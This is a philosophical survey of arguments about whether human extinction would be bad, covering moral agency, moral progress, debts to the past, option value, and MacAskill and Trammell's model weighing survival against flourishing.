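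Ord was once drawn to something like the equivalence view. The New York Review of Books quotes him admitting that as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in the idea that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about wrongness from contractualism, the theory that, roughly, an act is wrong if it breaches a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people now alive, and cause them psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two, so existing people could not reasonably reject a principle that permitted extinction but did nothing to them against their will.

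Her theory is about which acts are wrong. It leaves open whether the world afterwards would be worse. Several philosophers have thought it would be worse, because it would contain no moral agents.

### Moral agents as valuable in themselves

Kant's view that creation without humans would be a mere waste comes from his account of what has absolute worth. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he argued that if the world had no point, neither human contemplation of it nor human happiness would give it one. He thought only a good will could, meaning the will of a person who does what is right because it is right. A planet of contented deer, or of contented people with no capacity for a good will, would therefore exist in vain.

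The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas based a duty on a similar thought. As Torres reports, Jonas held that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for their actions, which makes us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". If we disappeared, so would the moral universe. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that nobody should act in a way that destroys the future possibility of human life. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he treated the continued existence of humankind as the first duty, owed to the idea of humanity and not to future individuals. This is one answer to Hook's worry about whom such a duty could be for, although it is odd to owe a duty to an idea.

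In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that if we are alone in the universe, we may be the only beings that will ever be able to choose something because it is right.

Duty, blame and moral understanding would end with the last moral agent, but on most theories of value a deer's pain would still be bad. So "the moral universe" can't mean everything that matters morally, and Jonas still has to explain why it would be bad if nobody had duties.

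Owen Clifton criticises a closely related view, that extinction is bad because rational activity would end. He argues in the abstract of his 2025 paper that we have reason "to make people rational, not to make rational people". If a girl exists, we have reason to teach her to think for herself, but it doesn't follow that we have reason to create a girl so that somebody will be thinking. The same seems true of moral agency, since parents who have good reason to raise their son to be kind don't have the same reason to have another kind son.

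A Kantian could reply that a good will has absolute worth, so the world is better with one in it, whether or not anybody benefits. But many Kantians think the right response to something with absolute worth is to respect it, not to produce more of it. People respect a woman's dignity by not lying to her or using her, and they don't respect her dignity more by having more children.

Clifton also discusses a difficulty for utilitarians that seems to affect Kant and Jonas too. A dreadful future with enough people in it might contain more happiness overall than a wonderful one, yet only the loss of the wonderful one seems a disaster. A dreadful future might also contain any amount of moral agency, since billions of people under a permanent tyranny could recognise moral reasons every day and be too frightened to act on them. This tyranny would preserve the existence of moral agents, if that is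 what matters. Jonas can plausibly say that such people hardly live responsible lives, but then he values what agents do with their capacities and not just their having them.

### Moral progress as an ideal good

People who care most about Parfit's "ideal goods" avoid this difficulty, because a tyranny where nothing improves would not satisfy them. One of these goods is moral progress, which Parfit described as "the continued advance towards a wholly just world-wide community". On this view, extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements would come in future generations.

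There is some evidence that moral progress is incomplete. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, and he counts the treatment of billions of animals in the modern meat industry among the remaining injustices.

It is less clear that moral progress is good in itself. Imagine two islands whose inhabitants now live in perfect justice. The people on the first island always have, while the ancestors of those on the second kept slaves for a thousand years and then slowly reformed. Only the second island has made moral progress, but hardly anyone would think it had the better history. The reformers deserve admiration, yet nobody would introduce slavery so that later generations could abolish it.

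If we value the justice that moral progress achieves rather than the progress itself, anyone who cites moral progress as a reason against extinction has to show that a just world is better than an empty one. A just world is certainly better than an unjust world with the same number of people. But someone could care about justice above all else and still think that an empty world is no worse than a just one, because it contains no injustice.

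### Debts to the past

Other arguments appeal to what we owe past generations. Ord writes, in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, that if we "drop the baton" we would fail to achieve what our ancestors hoped for, betray their trust, and fail in any duty we have to pass on the work they did for us. Kaczmarek and Beard similarly argue, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, that even if all of humanity agreed to die out, doing so would wrong the people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for the good of posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

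In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects to the argument that extinction would spoil past sacrifices, because it is ambiguous what realising the benefits of a sacrifice means. The ambiguity could matter for, say, a printer who spent ten years in prison for publishing pamphlets against slavery. If he wanted to free the people enslaved at the time, the benefit came when they went free, and extinction two centuries later can't take it away. If he wanted no later generation to keep slaves, a world with no later generations gives him what he wanted. Extinction spoils his sacrifice only if he wanted as many people as possible to enjoy a world without slavery. Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence can be an important benefit to a person.

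A defender of the argument could answer that people have a duty to get as much good as they can out of sacrifices made for them. This seems too strong. If a father works double shifts so that his daughter can go to university, perhaps she shouldn't waste the opportunity. But his effort does not oblige her to have children, even though more people would benefit from it if she did.

The past also contains wrongs that nobody has put right. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, cites Ord among the philosophers who think humanity has a reason to continue because nobody could make amends for these wrongs after extinction, but rejects their argument. The argument is a natural one for anyone who believes, with Williams, that our society is probably committing some great wrong now.

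### Reasons that apply only if people exist

Knutzen distinguishes moral goods from nonmoral ones. Moral goods are fairness, equality, the absence of exploitation and whatever else makes collective life decent and just. Nonmoral goods, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, make life worth living. We ought to build fair institutions, but according to Knutzen our reason for doing so is a reason to ensure that institutions are fair if humanity continues, not a reason to ensure that it continues.

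He compares feeding everyone with sending another probe into space. Feeding everyone may be more important, but the need to feed people is not a reason to keep humanity going, whereas the chance of finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. Moral reasons may be more urgent, but on his account they apply only once something else has made it worth keeping humanity going.

Promises work the same way. A man who has promised to meet a friend at noon has a reason to be there, but no reason to make promises so that the world will contain more kept ones.

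An Earth without people would have no hungry children to feed and no corrupt courts to reform. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the goal of a just society is enough to show that extinction would be bad. Knutzen says much the same about making amends. We have reason to commemorate past wrongs and put them right, but he doesn't find this a compelling reason to perpetuate the species.

The reply is less convincing for some debts. Suppose a chemical company has poisoned a village's wells. Its directors can't get out of paying compensation by dissolving the company. The debt is a good moral reason to keep the company running until it has paid, because the villagers will still be ill after the company has gone.

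When humanity dies out peacefully, its human victims and their heirs disappear along with the people who owe them something. The childless last generation could spend its final century making amends to anyone with a claim, so it would have a reason to act quickly but would not need to have children. If some repair took three centuries, most of the people it helped would be people who did not have to be born. After the last generation had done all it could, only the dead would still have a claim, and remembering them for a few more centuries seems a weak reason to continue the species.

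Animals are in the same position as the villagers, because the carbon dioxide people have put into the air will go on affecting animals whether or not any people remain. If humans owe it to those animals to clean it up, they have a reason to keep someone around who can do it. Knutzen's examples all concern justice among people, so they don't show that this reason depends on people continuing to exist.

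### Unfinished work

Knutzen still thinks extinction would be bad, for a reason the British philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978. Bennett thought it would be a shame if humanity stopped soon, because its past seemed to him "an exciting story that involves some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He did not think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them. He regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference with no principle behind it. Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason other people could accept.

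He begins by pointing out that most of human culture is recent. Our ancestors took about a million years to get from one type of stone tool to the next. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old. In 200 years, chimpanzees will probably be living much as they do now, but nobody can say what humans will be doing. It would be strange if a species changing this quickly had already done everything worth doing.

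Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value. Something has perpetuation-value if it is good for it to go on, and progress-value if it is good to complete it or get nearer to completing it. Science has progress-value because people can get closer to its goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Art probably doesn't, since painting has no finished state to work towards. Knutzen repeats a story that Picasso came out of the Lascaux caves saying that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It may still be good for people to go on painting for ever, in which case painting has perpetuation-value.

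Setting out to reach a goal does not by itself make the goal worth reaching. A climber who is halfway up a mountain has reason to finish only if the climb is an achievement or a fine experience. Likewise, humanity has reason to finish only those projects whose completion would be good.

Many accounts of why extinction is bad rely on perpetuation-value. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from living people's attachment to humanity and its ways of life, and holds that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. He can therefore answer the complaint in The New York Review of Books that Ord's *The Precipice* doesn't properly explain why the end of humanity should matter to people alive now. But Knutzen points out that if preservation is what matters, each generation could be satisfied with a culture that never changed again.

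The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a species might be, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. This gives people a reason to prevent extinction even if they have no reason to create happy individuals. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against views that add a value of this kind to the welfare of future lives, because he thinks conflicts between the two are inevitable. For example, if humanity could survive only in misery, someone who thinks humanity's own value is large might have to recommend keeping it going anyway.

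Scheffler's and Frick's views can both explain why losing humanity would be bad, but neither makes moral progress the reason. A society locked into today's values, with its factory farms still running, would sustain humanity and preserve much of what people are attached to. Scheffler allows that people may be attached to the struggle for a more just world, and those people would mind if it stopped, but for everyone else the end of moral progress need not be a loss.

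Progress-value would no longer give a reason to avoid extinction if humanity one day understood everything it could and had no other worthwhile project to finish. Knutzen accepts this because he offers unfinished work as one reason among several. He also has to explain why finishing matters if it makes nobody's life better. He imagines people holding lights in a chain that would form a beautiful pattern from space, though no one will ever see it and it does nothing for the people holding the lights. He agrees that this would be pointless. He argues that science is different because understanding nature is worth having and gives meaning to the lives of people who take part.

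Knutzen thinks we can see this value by comparing two futures in which people are equally well off on average. Humanity could last a long time and learn little more, or last a shorter time and reach its full cultural potential. The longer future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful. This is a reasonable point, though readers who care only about welfare will say they prefer the longer future.

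A more serious difficulty is that science may not need moral agents. Machines with no grasp of right and wrong might be able to complete physics. Knutzen writes about human beings carrying the work forward, and he would presumably want somebody to find it meaningful, but neither requires anyone to be able to recognise an injustice. Unfinished science therefore gives us a reason to keep inquirers in existence, whether or not they are moral agents.

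Moral inquiry fits Knutzen's description of a project with progress-value. If there are moral truths, it has a goal that people can get nearer to, and each generation can build on the work of the last. It may also be even less complete than physics, if Parfit was right that the study of ethics without religion is still young. Knutzen counts knowledge as a nonmoral good and doesn't make an exception for moral knowledge. So his argument seems to allow that improvement in moral belief could be a reason to continue, even though improvement in institutions is not. This would be harder to defend if, as Kitcher holds, moral progress has no final goal.

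The value of moral understanding for its own sake would also be a rather detached reason to keep moral agents in existence. Most people who want to know whether fish feel pain, or whether prisons are just, want to know so that fish and prisoners will fare better. If understanding these things were worth having only for its own sake, it might matter about as much as finding out how many galaxies there are. It matters much more if there is someone it could help.

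### What agents can do for other beings

Ord's main argument is that humanity matters most as the only known moral agent, one that can balance resources among species and prevent suffering. He says in an interview with Fitch that if we had never emerged, chimpanzees would not have taken on this job. He thinks of humanity as a steward of what is valuable, not as the only thing that has value.

Knutzen's reply does not defeat this argument. By analogy, the only ambulance crew in a remote mountain valley ought to share its night shifts fairly, but this is no reason to have a crew, since without one there would be no shifts to share. The people who fall off the mountain are a reason to have a crew, because they will fall whether or not there is one. Justice among humans is like the fair sharing of shifts, while a deer with gut worms is like an injured climber, because it will be in pain whether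 or not humans exist.

Knutzen might answer that he was using "moral" narrowly, for goods that make collective life just, and that relieving an animal's pain is not one of them. That would be a fair answer, but it would concede the point, because his argument would then not cover reasons that come from the needs of beings outside human society.

The ambulance example also raises a problem for equivalence views. Torres argues that Being Extinct is not bad, partly because nobody would be there to suffer from humanity's absence, so it would harm no one. This is convincing if the Earth is lifeless afterwards. But if animals remain and humans would have helped them, some of them do suffer from our absence. Even the peaceful end we began with, which everyone able to agree to had accepted, could be bad for them.

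Ord's argument does not rely on the disputed claim that we have reason to create happy beings. People who reject that claim usually still think it good to relieve the suffering of a being that exists, or that will exist anyway. Human extinction would affect which deer were born, but there would be deer in pain either way.

His bolder suggestion to Fitch does bear on the dispute: humans could keep the biosphere going for several billion years after the brightening Sun would otherwise have killed it, or take it to planets around other stars. But the extra animals would exist only because humans had acted, so rescuing the biosphere would be more like having children than like treating the sick. To call it a benefit, we would have to think that wild animals' lives are good on the whole, and either that adding good lives makes the world better or that the biosphere is valuable in itself.

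Ord's argument would give no reason to regret the absence of moral agents in a lifeless world, or in one where machines had left no sentient beings alive, because a steward would have nothing to look after. It also doesn't favour humans over other stewards. If a machine civilisation understood suffering and set out to reduce it, the deer would have the steward they needed, and anyone who still regretted human extinction would need another reason, such as Scheffler's or Frick's.

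Stewardship is a reason to keep humans in existence only if they also do more good than harm. Benatar and May could argue that humans do more harm, given how they treat farm animals and how little they do for wild ones. Ord claims that humans are the only beings able to act on moral reasons, but this does not show that they will do so.

Moral progress matters most if moral agents are to be stewards of other animals. People who thought of animals as property for the next million years would probably be poor stewards, however clearly they reasoned about everything else. Those who kept finding and correcting their mistakes might start badly and still do a great deal of good, because they would have hundreds of millions of years to do it. Moral progress would then be valuable mainly because it benefited others. It would give us a reason to keep moral agents in existence only if they were likely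 to keep making it and later generations could still undo earlier mistakes.

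## Survival as a way of keeping moral mistakes correctable

Moral agents can correct a mistake only while some of them are alive, so even people who doubt that humanity's future will be good might want humanity to survive for now. Later generations will probably know more and could change course if things were going badly.

A couple who can't decide whether to sell a family house may rent it out for a year first, because they can always sell it later but might never be able to buy it back. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) applied this idea to the future of humanity. He argued that if we are deeply unsure what humanity should ultimately aim for, we have a lot to gain by protecting, and if possible strengthening, people's capacity "to recognize value and to steer the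 future accordingly". He concluded that we must prevent any existential catastrophe, whether extinction or a permanent and drastic failure to develop well.

Rozendal's *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a 2019 master's thesis, reports that MacAskill made a similar point in 2014. MacAskill wrote that if we continue to exist, we can always let ourselves go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce our numbers.

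The argument should appeal to anyone who agrees with Williams that our society is probably committing some great wrong without recognising it. It doesn't require confidence that the future will be good, only that survivors would probably notice if it wasn't and do something about it.

### How much the option is worth

Suppose humanity's survival is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and extinction is worth 0. A planet of animals could be better or worse than nothing, but zero keeps the arithmetic simple. If nobody can ever change course, the expected value of survival is 7 − 3 = 4. Now suppose our successors may find out that their future is bad and end it before it does much harm, so that it is worth 0 instead of −10.

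| What our successors would do | Expected value of continuing | Added by the option |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop a bad future | 7 | 3 |
| Stop a bad future in 60% of cases, however things are going | 7 − (0.3 × 0.4 × 10) = 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Never stop a bad future, because every bad future has successors who wouldn't | 7 − 3 = 4 | 0 |

In the last row, 60% of all possible futures could still have successors wise enough to stop a bad future, but all of those futures would be good ones that didn't need stopping.

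The option matters most to pessimists. If the two probabilities are swapped, continuing is worth −4 without the option, so a pessimist would prefer extinction. If successors always stopped a bad future, continuing would be worth 3. If they did so 60% of the time, it would be worth 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, barely better than extinction. If the successors in every bad future were unwilling to stop it, the value would be −4 again.

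Ending civilisation is also a crude way to correct a mistake. In the original example, if the successors who would have stopped a bad future could instead make it as good as the others, the 60% case would be worth 7.6. A society that discovered its digital workers were suffering would not need to die out if it could free them. Successors could also misuse the option to end civilisation. Rozendal points out that a small group might end humanity when its prospects were excellent. If this happened in one good future in ten and nobody stopped the bad ones, continuing would be worth 6.3 − 3 = 3.3, less than if nobody had the option.

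### Successors who would not use it

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the real situation is close to the last row of the table. They focus on the option of deciding not to settle other planets, because most of the beings who might ever live would live in space, so most of the possible good and evil would be there too.

To make that decision well, later people would need good values and a good idea of what settling space would be like. They would also have to resist strong economic pressure to go, and cooperate so well that no group set off without permission. A little progress on each would not be enough. If people were that wise and unselfish, they would probably settle space fairly decently, so there would be less reason to stop them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the disvalue in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, and these agents would make a worse decision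 than we would.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. If indifferent agents settle space, the result is worth −100 on a moral view that gives priority to preventing suffering and −5 on a view that also values creating happiness. If good agents settle it, the values are −10 and +100. When all four combinations are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who came to accept the first view would choose not to settle space, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option not to settle therefore removes 10 of the 115 units of possible disvalue but leaves the −100 unchanged. In a separate model, which assumes 90% confidence that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth 0.07.

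The researcher Lukas Gloor makes the same objection in a passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks most future suffering would come from developments that unexpectedly passed a point of no return, rather than from choices people made after years of careful thought. The post also quotes a guide by Anthony DiGiovanni, who says that people who settled distant stars before thinking enough about ethics might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards. A commenter on the post questions whether careful thought would help at all, since nobody would be reassured if machines that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first reflected for a long time on whether to make them green or blue.

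The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that the option is worthless. A future could be bad because the people in charge don't care, or because they don't know something. Suppose a well-meaning society builds billions of digital minds that suffer, but wrongly believes that they feel nothing. That future is terrible, but a discovery about consciousness might be enough to make the society stop causing the suffering. Even indifferent societies have sometimes reformed. Many people who profited from the slave trade cared little about its victims, and their countries still abolished it.

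If successors stopped one bad future in five in the original example, continuing would be worth 4.6, which is better than 4 but well below 7. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the option is worth more to someone who trusts later generations and is mainly unsure which moral view is right. It is worth nothing to someone who mainly worries that later generations will be selfish. Gloor also thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants might learn something that changes how we should think about these risks.

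### Why Brauner and Grosse-Holz still favour survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not rely much on the option. They first extended present trends into space but got no clear answer. In their model, the result was positive if they weighted each animal's welfare by its neuron count, but negative if they used the square root of that count, which gives insects more weight.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future agents will want. Agents who care about ethics will have more time and knowledge than we do, so they should end up wanting some of what we would want if we thought for long enough. Agents who don't care about ethics are more likely to be indifferent than malicious. Good agents would therefore use a lot of resources to make the world as good as possible, and hardly anyone would try to make it as bad as possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the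 better futures probably contain more value than the worse ones contain disvalue.

They also point out that if humans don't settle space, someone else may. A pessimist who thinks human settlers would do more harm than good should expect aliens, or a later species from Earth, to do even worse. She should therefore be less opposed to human survival than if the alternative were an empty universe.

The universe may also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call "wild guesses" that there is a 20% chance we would come to care about things that already exist out there, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what was bad. They also assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruism as on deliberately doing the opposite. About 5% of the resources would then go to relieving existing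 disvalue (0.2 × 0.25 × 39/40) and 2.5% to creating more. On these figures, even someone who cared only about preventing disvalue should want humanity to survive.

The remaining reasons concern the side effects of trying to prevent extinction. Measures against pandemics or nuclear war also make lesser disasters less likely, and a society that barely survived one might have worse values or rush to develop dangerous technology. One rough estimate is that preventing these lesser disasters has about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. This work also tends to promote peace and cooperation. These are good reasons to work on pandemics, but someone who thought extinction would be no loss could accept them too, so they don't show that human survival is good in itself.

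### DiGiovanni's critique

DiGiovanni accepts that the distant future matters morally but thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz are too optimistic about it. His first disagreement is about whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, and small amounts of happiness add up without limit, then a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers is worse than some world where even more people live in agony but a vast number of others have lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni finds it so hard to accept that he considers it at least as reasonable to hold that nothing can outweigh the worst suffering. On that view, a future could be terrible even if almost everyone in it was happy.

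He also argues that good futures may be much harder to produce than bad ones. Many people think a truly good life needs friendship, knowledge, freedom and much else, and that a life missing some of these would be far worse. Intense pain alone is enough to make a life very bad. If so, even agents who don't want to do harm might produce a lot that is bad and little that is good. This weakens the argument that, because hardly anyone aims at evil, good futures outweigh bad ones, though it has less force for people who think simple pleasure is enough for a good life.

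DiGiovanni accepts most of the guesses about relieving suffering in space but not the ratio of 40 to 1. He thinks it should be at most 10 to 1, because many agents who consider themselves altruists might want to spread life, which would spread suffering too. At 10 to 1, 10% of the resources would create disvalue and only about 4.5% would relieve it. Neither ratio is based on evidence, so the calculation mainly shows how much depends on what later people count as helping.

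The argument about other settlers also needs probabilities. If there is a one in five chance that others would settle space after human extinction, their settlements would have to be more than five times as bad as ours for a pessimist to prefer human survival. DiGiovanni sees no strong evidence that they would be that much worse. Other settlers would also probably start millions of years later and reach less of the universe.

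His historical example bears on whether we can count on later generations. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause. They would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to spread. A society can correct old mistakes while making a new one that harms far more beings.

DiGiovanni still does not recommend making extinction more likely. He thinks doing so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with other values, and might instead cause a disaster short of extinction. He also thinks moral uncertainty and common sense count against it. He would rather people work on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

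### Would survivors agree on the right values?

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research organisation Forethought, examines whether people would find out what is best and act on it. They start from an earlier essay's claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. That alone wouldn't make such a future unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, people might reach such a future if most of them came to understand what was good and wanted to bring it about.

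Some people want to do good, whatever it turns out to be, and would change their plans if they learned that they were wrong about it. Correcting moral mistakes depends largely on such people. A woman who cares about poor people and believes that helping them is best may instead have no interest in finding out whether something else is better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that there will be enough of them. People today agree widely on the value of health and wealth, but partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. When everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. People also have reasons to appear to agree. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation against it after heavy pressure from the American government. Finally, people have done little moral thinking compared with what may be possible, and their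 views may diverge as they do more of it, just as two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after walking ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people will correct their remaining errors. Our values come from the history we are judging, so it isn't surprising that we approve of where it led. Many improvements happened because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. The chickens that people now kill, about 200 million a day, can't campaign for themselves in these ways. Engineers might even design digital minds that never complain about being servants, although their servitude might still be wrong.

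Advanced AI could help people think, but they would have to want its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a man choosing a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after thousands of years of ethical reflection he would no longer put his partner's interests above a stranger's, but he will probably still buy the present. Politicians likewise tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken.

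Wealth might help too, because people who already have everything they want for themselves may spend more on others. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish desires, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival, also have no natural limit.

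The two also consider different views about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, people might discover the right values but find them too strange to want to act on. If there are no moral facts independent of us, the gap between what morality requires and what people want is smaller, but there is also less reason to expect people to agree with each other. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences were best, and nothing outside their own attitudes would settle the matter.

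These arguments are persuasive about reaching the best possible future, but the argument from option value only requires survivors to recognise that something is terrible and stop it. People who could never agree on an ideal society might all agree that it should contain no torture. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect people with different values to agree most about the first improvements on their lists, such as curing diseases that are easy to treat. Cases where people don't see a victim at all, as with the chickens, are harder.

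The survivors who correct moral mistakes might not have to be human. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that shared human nature alone would lead people to agree, because human preferences are too vague to settle so many detailed questions. People would more likely agree because something about the world drew them towards the right view, such as the force of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that could draw aliens and machines towards it too. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, option value is a reason to keep capable moral agents in existence, whether or not they are human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz would favour humans more, because they think our considered values may depend partly on being human.

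### Bargaining instead of agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining between people who disagree. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Or people who cared only about bliss and people who cared mainly about wisdom could together build a society that was both blissful and wise.

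This kind of trade could protect beings that most people ignored. If it cost very little to make digital minds happier, the few people who cared about them could pay everyone else to do it. A mistake could then be corrected without most people recognising it as one, though someone with something to offer would still have to recognise it.

The *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of the essay, raises the possibility of a similar compromise about successors. One contribution contrasts people who think a great future must keep recognisably human values with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI but may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

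Trade works less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that each wanted to fill the universe with temples to their own god would have little to offer each other, even though their values looked similar. Trade also depends on who has power at the start. If a handful of people control everything, there may be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. If a majority vote decides everything, the majority may ban something that matters enormously to a minority and hardly at all to anyone else.

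The most serious danger is threats. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who did care handed over their resources. If they gave in, they would have fewer resources for doing good, and if they refused, he might carry out the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, even a small number of such threats could destroy most of the value of the future or make it worse than extinction. They aren't sure that a legal system could reliably prevent threats and also be stable and acceptable to everyone.

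MacAskill once thought that the future, if we survive, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. But even a future that achieved only 5% of its potential value could be far better than the present, and its inhabitants might have corrected many terrible mistakes.

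## Weighing survival against making the future better

If humanity survives but achieves only 5% to 10% of what it could, as MacAskill expects, it will miss most of the possible value without suffering any catastrophe. Someone with money or a career to give could try to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

### Surviving and Flourishing

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell use a simple model to compare improving our chances of survival with making the future better. They assign total extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" a value of 1. A best feasible future is so good that only about one future in 10,000 would turn out better. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid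 that loss.

The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving times the value of surviving, plus the chance of not surviving times the value of that. MacAskill and Trammell treat the value of not surviving as roughly zero, which leaves a product:

EV ≈ S × F

They also assume that nothing people do now affects the chance of surviving in later centuries, so they can leave that chance out.

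Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so the future has an expected value of 0.08. Raising S to 1 would increase this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 1 would increase it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses an S of more than 80% and an F of less than 10%, and says these figures are close to his own views.

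The ratio of the two gains equals the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing. Here the odds are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. The table gives this case and three others that MacAskill and Trammell consider, which range from cautious to extreme.

| S | F | Gain from raising S to 1 | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
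| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

S and F may also be linked. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are the same as before, 10% and 20%, but 19 of every 20 catastrophes happen in the badly run world. A world saved from catastrophe is therefore probably a badly run one. The expected F of a rescued world is only 1.9%, so removing all the risk would add 0.0038 instead of 0.02.

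That example is invented, and the link could also run the other way. If the best possible software is far more efficient than today's, an AI takeover may be more likely, but a future that avoided one could contain more value. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is probably stronger, though they call this debatable.

### How a rich and peaceful future could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a low F in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). "Eutopia" is their word for a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. They begin by calling the present a moral catastrophe. They mean mainly a great loss of value, whoever is to blame, whereas Williams used the phrase for wrongdoing.

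A society can be richer than any before it and still look deeply flawed from most moral points of view. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of murders. People who care equally about everyone in the world see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Many socialists see extreme inequality, and environmentalists see species disappearing. Some of these complaints conflict, but someone can reject several of them and still agree that society is deeply flawed.

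Greater wealth might remove some of these flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they like and cause hardly any animal suffering. They argue that even this society could miss out on most of the value it could achieve, perhaps without anyone noticing.

For example, a future society might own digital minds as people now own software. The minds might have much worse lives than they could have had, or owning them might be wrong even if they were content. If society instead gave every digital mind a vote, they might soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. People might also fill whole planets with beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. That might be close to ideal if only happiness matters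 and close to worthless if the other things matter too, and the beings wouldn't complain in either case.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one very low score makes the total value low. A future that scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five factors but 0.03 on a sixth would have an average score of 0.78, but the product would be only 0.02. Similarly, severe depression can make a person's life go badly even when everything else is going well.

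In the simplest version of their model, each future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors. The product of the scores averages about 0.03, and one future in a thousand exceeds about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible result, the average future achieves about 6.5% of it, which is close to MacAskill's own estimate of F.

This result depends on the number of factors and on their independence. With only two factors, the average product is 25%. The factors may also not be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other hard questions well too. If a single underlying quality determined all five scores, so that they were always equal, the average product would be about 17%.

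Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by comparing gambles, so an F of 0.1 also means that guaranteed survival, with the prospects we now have, is no better than a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people will find this hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that choosing the gamble might still be wrong, but anyone who thinks the guarantee is clearly better should use a higher F.

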